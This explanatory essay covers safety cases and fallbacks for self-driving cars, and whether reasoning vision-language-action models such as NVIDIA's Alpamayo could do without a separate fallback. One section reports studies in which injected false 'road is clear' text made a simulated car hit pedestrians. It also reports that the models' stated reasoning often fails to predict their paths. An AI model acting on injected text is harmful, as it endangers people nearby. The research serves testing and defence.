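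### Can a maker judge its own argument?

A maker that writes its own safety case chooses the claims, the evidence and often the threshold for success. The European Transport Safety Council objected to this in its comments on the draft EU rules. It wants regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and makers to show that they meet it. It also questioned how anyone would verify that a vehicle meets the requirement to recognise the limits of its operational design domain and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre there.

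Carmakers share part of this complaint. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety, and that "competent and careful" has no objective measure. It notes that the UN draft does not specify how many scenarios would be sufficient, which leaves makers facing an "infinite test space". It would prefer measurable criteria developed through further research, and quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such standards "do not yet exist".

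Both sides would like numbers, but nobody has them for the unforeseen part of the problem. In the meantime, a regulator could set limits on what companies can already count, such as how long stopped cars may block a street or how many surprises the fallback may miss in a replay. The Good–Turing estimate could also help address the complaint about endless testing, because a maker has searched enough when the share of surprises that are new to it falls below an agreed level and stays there.

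A second objection is that people who write an argument that their product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a recent safety case, and an independent adviser had taken part in the work. In a 2009 review for the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway. A company with millions of failure-free miles could easily make the same assumption about its fallback.

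Independent review is the usual remedy. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asks for reviewers from outside the company, public summaries of each safety case, and regular updates based on what happens on the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow reviewers from inside the company if they are separate from the development team. It warns that outside experts are scarce, that they would see trade secrets, and that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the UN draft expects.

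Internal reviewers can question the engineers daily and search raw data that an outsider would need weeks to understand, but they work for the company that decides when the cars launch. The Nimrod case suggests that an outside reviewer's name on the document doesn't guarantee a sound review either, so it matters a great deal whether reviewers can pick their own samples. A reviewer who chooses 100 stops at random from the fleet's records will learn more than one who reads 100 that the company selected.

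Carmakers worry about lawsuits because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. An engineer who writes "we are unsure whether the monitor detects floodwater" may later hear the sentence read to a jury. A maker that fears this will write more cautiously, which makes the safety case less useful to everybody, including its own engineers. The group asks for legal protection for internal analyses. A narrow protection for stated doubts could be worth having, but it should not cover counts of events, because the public needs them and recording them does not require engineers to be candid about their doubts.

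Replacing the safety case with a fixed set of tests would not solve the problem, because makers would prepare for those tests. The UN draft lets countries run their own confirmatory tests, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft does not define the scenarios precisely. That vagueness is an advantage when checking how well a fallback copes with the unforeseen, because a test can only check this if the maker does not know the scenario in advance.

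Regulators may already have a source of such tests, since a situation that is new to one maker may be familiar to another. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. Sharing every unforeseen situation immediately could improve all makers' cars sooner, but a regulator that held some back for a few months could first test each company's fallback on events that only its competitors had met. This would delay some fixes, so the regulator should not hold back anything that has already injured someone. Makers would also have to trust the regulator with their failures, and the carmakers' group has already asked that no assessment draw on what an authority learned from a competitor's system.

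## Could a car that reasons about new situations do without a separate fallback?

Secret tests of a car's fallback make sense only if the car will still need one. Some developers hope to build cars that very rarely need a fallback because they can work out what to do in new situations.

### The case for a car that seldom stops

People can handle unfamiliar situations on the road without a list of edge cases. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break but still stayed behind the weaving patrol car. A model that has learned from enough text, images and recorded driving might also respond well to situations it hasn't seen before.

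An article on the Israeli technology site CTech calls the ability to reason about new situations common sense. An experienced driver knows that standing water may hide a washed-out road and that temporary construction signs override permanent lane markings. A car that reliably reasoned this way would have stayed out of the flood in San Antonio and probably out of many closed freeway lanes.

Fallbacks also cause harm. Stopped robotaxis have delayed an ambulance and blocked fire crews, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. A car that could handle more situations would stop less often. When stopping was the best response, it could plan to pull over just as it plans a lane change, so a separate system for stopping would rarely be needed.

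The chip maker NVIDIA makes a large part of this argument for its Alpamayo family of driving models, which it says "can think through novel or rare scenarios step by step".

### From camera images to a path

Older designs divide driving among separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers define what passes between them. An end-to-end system uses one trained model instead. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model that also produces text, which developers call its reasoning because the model writes it before producing the car's path.

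NVIDIA describes one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Suppose that construction barriers block the left side of the lane ahead:

1. Two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply images from the last two seconds. The model also receives the car's own recent movements.
2. A vision encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, which are units that a language model can process.
3. The language model writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid the barriers.
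4. A decoder starts with random values for acceleration and steering and refines them in a few steps, using what the language model has computed from the images and the text. The result is a trajectory of 64 points covering about six seconds.
5. Control software steers and brakes along the trajectory while the model starts again with new images.

NVIDIA trained the model on recorded driving and then on 700,000 clips with written explanations. Each explanation had to lead to a decision from a fixed list and could cite only causes visible before the decision. The list has seven decisions about speed and eight about position, including pulling over for an emergency stop. The causes are open-ended, so the model can respond to an object nobody listed, but it learns only a limited set of responses.

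The recordings cover 80,000 hours, or 2.4 million miles at an average of 30 mph. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles therefore has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing in them. For anything rarer, the model depends on general knowledge from its earlier training, which included 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Other developers are adding more explanations. Motional, another self-driving company, for example, offers a dataset with 247,000 reasoning annotations, some of which compare what would happen if the car acted differently.

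NVIDIA has since released two more models in the series. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes the first, which has a newer language model and further training by trial and error. In June, NVIDIA (2026) introduced the second, the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, along with a tool for training models on the simulated consequences of their own driving. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*, developers are meant to use the Alpamayo models to teach smaller models that run in the car.

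### Tests on difficult scenes

An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the path the car took in a recorded drive. The plan has no effect on the recording, so a small steering error never carries the car towards the kerb. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan, and the next images depend on where it ends up. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator redraws the camera view from the car's new position at every step.

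*Alpamayo-R1* compares the reasoning model with a version that NVIDIA trained to produce only trajectories:

| Test | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, difficult scenes: average distance from the recorded path | 0.994 metres | 0.868 metres |
| Closed-loop: scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17% (±3) | 11% (±2) |
| Closed-loop: scenes with a close encounter | 4% (±3) | 3% (±2) |
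| Closed-loop: distance between such events | 0.38 km | 0.50 km |
| Closed-loop: the same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km | 0.87 km |

The open-loop result overstates the accuracy of both versions, because the model made six predictions for each scene and the researchers scored only the closest. A car has to pick one before it knows what happens next. In a separate test on the wider set of clips, the most likely of six predictions was off by about 2 metres on average.

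The closed-loop test used 75 scenes of 20 seconds, or 25 minutes of driving in all. With reasoning, the car left the drivable area in about 8 scenes instead of about 13, which is encouraging. The number of scenes with close encounters fell by about one, which is well within the margin of error, although NVIDIA presents it as a 25% reduction.

The other vehicles and pedestrians in this test repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) counts a simulation as closed-loop only if the surrounding traffic also reacts. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from its recorded path, to avoid errors in the redrawn images. That rule may have removed some of the worst failures, and it makes the test poorly suited to judging manoeuvres such as crossing a lane to pull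 over.

NVIDIA also drove a test car with the model through city streets without human intervention, but did not report the distance or any rare scenes. Waymo's evidence for its own research model, EMMA, is open-loop, meaning that EMMA planned trajectories for recorded drives but did not control a car. Like NVIDIA's model, EMMA generates a rationale before its trajectory, and its planning results on a public set of recorded drives were among the best at the time, according to notes on a conference talk by AI Engineer (2025).

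None of these tests measures how often a reasoning car would need a fallback, or whether it would stop when it should.

### Does the car do what the text says?

Engineers could read a car's written reasoning to find out why the car stopped, and a monitor could read it to catch a bad decision, but only if the car's path follows from that reasoning.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues checked whether cars went left or right as the models' reasoning said they would (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). AutoVLA, a model from another research group, went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both close to the rate expected by chance.

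That comparison may understate how well the Alpamayo models' paths match their reasoning. The researchers judged direction by where each path ended, and much of the reasoning concerns small shifts within a lane. A car that moves left around a parked lorry could finish on the "wrong" side if it then returns or if the road bends right, even though it did what the text described. Still, the result shows that a reader cannot rely on the text to predict where the car will be a few seconds later.

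Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to allow for changes caused by wording alone. Reversing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. For AutoVLA and a model called ORION, deleting the reasoning generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

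In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found something similar in ORION. They inserted text that made the model brake, and the effect was almost the same after they shuffled the words into nonsense. Repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. ORION's explanations usually matched its driving, but apparently because both depended on the same images.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the text had a strong effect on speed. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted false text about a car ahead on an empty road, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than normal after six seconds. They then put a real obstacle on the road and inserted text saying that the road was clear:

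| Obstacle | Without the false text | With the false text |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Stopped every time | Hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian in the centre | Stopped every time | Hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 trials |
| Stopped car filling the lane | Stopped every time | Stopped every time |

There were only four trials each, and the researchers supplied the false text continuously. Alpamayo's developers trained it on real video, so the simulator's images probably also made it depend more on the text than it would on a real street. But the trials do show that a model that follows its reasoning also follows the mistakes in it. If it ignored its reasoning, though, nobody could use its explanations.

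Training can make a model's text and actions agree more. NVIDIA scored whether the two matched on both speed and direction, and agreement was 62% before trial-and-error training. When the training rewarded only good explanations, the explanations improved but agreement fell to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency raised agreement to 85%. NVIDIA measured this on a small version of the model. Manalu and colleagues note that the R1 model they tested had not had this training, so their results don't conflict with NVIDIA's.

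### Time to think

A car that reasons about a new situation must finish reasoning before the scene changes. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to generate about 40 tokens of text. A car at 100 km/h travels less than 3 metres in 99 milliseconds, so the model is fast enough for ordinary driving.

Forty tokens is a sentence or two. A page of reasoning, with ten times as many tokens, would take about 0.7 seconds at the same rate, and the car would travel 20 metres in that time. Larger models are usually slower. Waymo describes vision-language models as "too slow for real-time control" and uses them only to give hints about unusual scenes to its faster driving software, which controls the car in the meantime.

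A slow answer is harmless if the car can safely wait for it. The taxi at the trench could stop at the kerb and take half a minute to work out a diversion. In faster traffic, the car first needs a safe place to wait, so longer reasoning makes a fallback more useful.

### Scenes unlike the training data

The argument for reasoning is strongest for unfamiliar scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5 did badly in one of the few tests on unfamiliar images. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on an empty residential road in the simulator. It got stuck in all four trials, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time.

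Artificial graphics differ from real video in almost every detail, so this is weak evidence of how the model would handle a fallen chimney on a real street. But on this road, the model's reasoning caused needless stops, which reasoning should reduce.

General knowledge cannot help if the model misperceives the scene. Koopman gives the example of a system whose makers collected data only on sunny days. When it rains, the camera images have different statistics from that data. A language model may have been trained on many texts about wet roads and still fail to recognise a pedestrian through rain on the lens. If its written reasoning omits the pedestrian, the rest of that reasoning can be sensible and still lead to a crash.

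Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, makes the same point about invented facts. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He adds that a car cannot click refresh when this happens.

### Can anyone set limits on a learned driver in advance?

NVIDIA's decoder produces only movements that a car can physically make. This rules out sideways jumps but not driving into a trench. NVIDIA also penalised unsafe paths during training, and the rate of close encounters fell from 6.2% to 3.7%. A penalty makes unsafe paths less likely but doesn't rule them out.

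Engineers cannot inspect a model's billions of parameters to find out when it will produce a dangerous path, and tests cannot cover every scene. With a separate checker like Pek's, they can at least state a limit before the car goes on the road.

### One learned driver or a separate check

Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, has relied on end-to-end learning since 2017. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, the host contrasts this with rivals' "massive hand-coded C++ code bases covering every possible edge case". The best argument for Wayve's approach is that no rival's code ever covered every edge case. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places versions 12 to 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in the same movement away from hand-written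 rules.

A company can train a single driving model and still check its output, so neither account shows whether Wayve or Tesla would trust the model alone. A human supervisor can also be the check. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", partly because human supervisors may handle novel situations before anyone notices them.

Waymo now uses a few large models instead of many small ones, which brings it closer to its rivals' approach. Unlike them, it keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It calls this layer "non-negotiable for safely scaling at L4" (Level 4). Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, because its long head start would be worth less if better AI let rivals catch up quickly.

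Waymo's layer is also more complex than the checkers that researchers such as Pek propose. Waymo says the layer uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it may have hidden weaknesses of its own. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* described the layer in December 2025, before the company's cars drove into closed lanes and a flooded road. The layer evidently didn't prevent those events, and Waymo has not explained why.

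NVIDIA promotes reasoning more strongly than Waymo does, but it too says its models are "underpinned by" a safety system called Halos. So the two companies disagree less about a separate safety layer than their marketing suggests.

Koopman doubts that any amount of learning will eliminate edge cases, which he calls "a problem that is never going away". In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he describes the core of safety engineering as "you identify the hazards and you mitigate the expected risks". By that standard, a maker that removes the fallback has to show what else deals with each hazard, and a better average score on difficult scenes would not be enough.

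### What better reasoning would change

Reasoning and checking prevent different mistakes. Suppose a learned driver produces ten dangerous plans every million miles. One results from an object the sensors miss, six would bring the car too close to something it has detected, and three disobey an order or enter a closed road where the way looks clear. A checker catches 99% of the six, and better reasoning prevents 90% of both the six and the three, but neither helps with the missed object.

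| Design | Dangerous plans that remain, per million miles |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Checker only | 4.1 |
| Better reasoning only | 1.9 |
| Both | 1.3 |

With these invented figures, better reasoning helps more than the checker, but adding the checker still removes about a third of what is left. The checker's 99% is also easier to verify before launch, because engineers can test it on millions of generated paths, and the scenes don't have to be rare or strange. To get much below 1.3, the maker would need better sensors or a second, independent way of detecting objects.

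Better reasoning should reduce the number of stops considerably. A car that could read a handwritten diversion sign at the trench would follow it. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and needs a fallback every 10,000 miles, it makes 400 stops a week. If reasoning resolves nine in ten of those situations, 40 stops remain, and they will tend to be the hardest ones. The company will also have a tenth as many real stops to learn from, so it will have to test deliberately whether its fallback works.

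Reasoning could also improve the remaining stops. A model that could infer what a fire station is for would avoid stopping in front of one. After a collision, it could account for the possibility that a missing pedestrian is under the car, which the Cruise software failed to do.

Reasoning can't repair a burst tyre or a failed computer. If the main computer fails, the reasoning stops too, and the backup has to stop the car without it. The emergency stop that Alpamayo learns can't replace this backup, because the same model has to be working to choose that stop.

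A maker can let the model ask for a stop at any time, or choose among stopping places that the checker has approved, but not let it approve a path that the checker rejects. Mistakes in the model's reasoning would then mostly cause needless stops, like those on the empty residential road, which are a nuisance but seldom as dangerous as hitting a pedestrian.

This arrangement works well for physical limits and less well for traffic laws. If the checker never lets the car cross a solid line, the car has to wait behind the fallen tree even when the model has interpreted the scene correctly. Letting the model override that rule when there is a good reason may also let it do so when the reason is false. The maker could allow such exceptions only at low speed, with a clear view and a safe way back into the lane, so that the car can recover if the reasoning is wrong.
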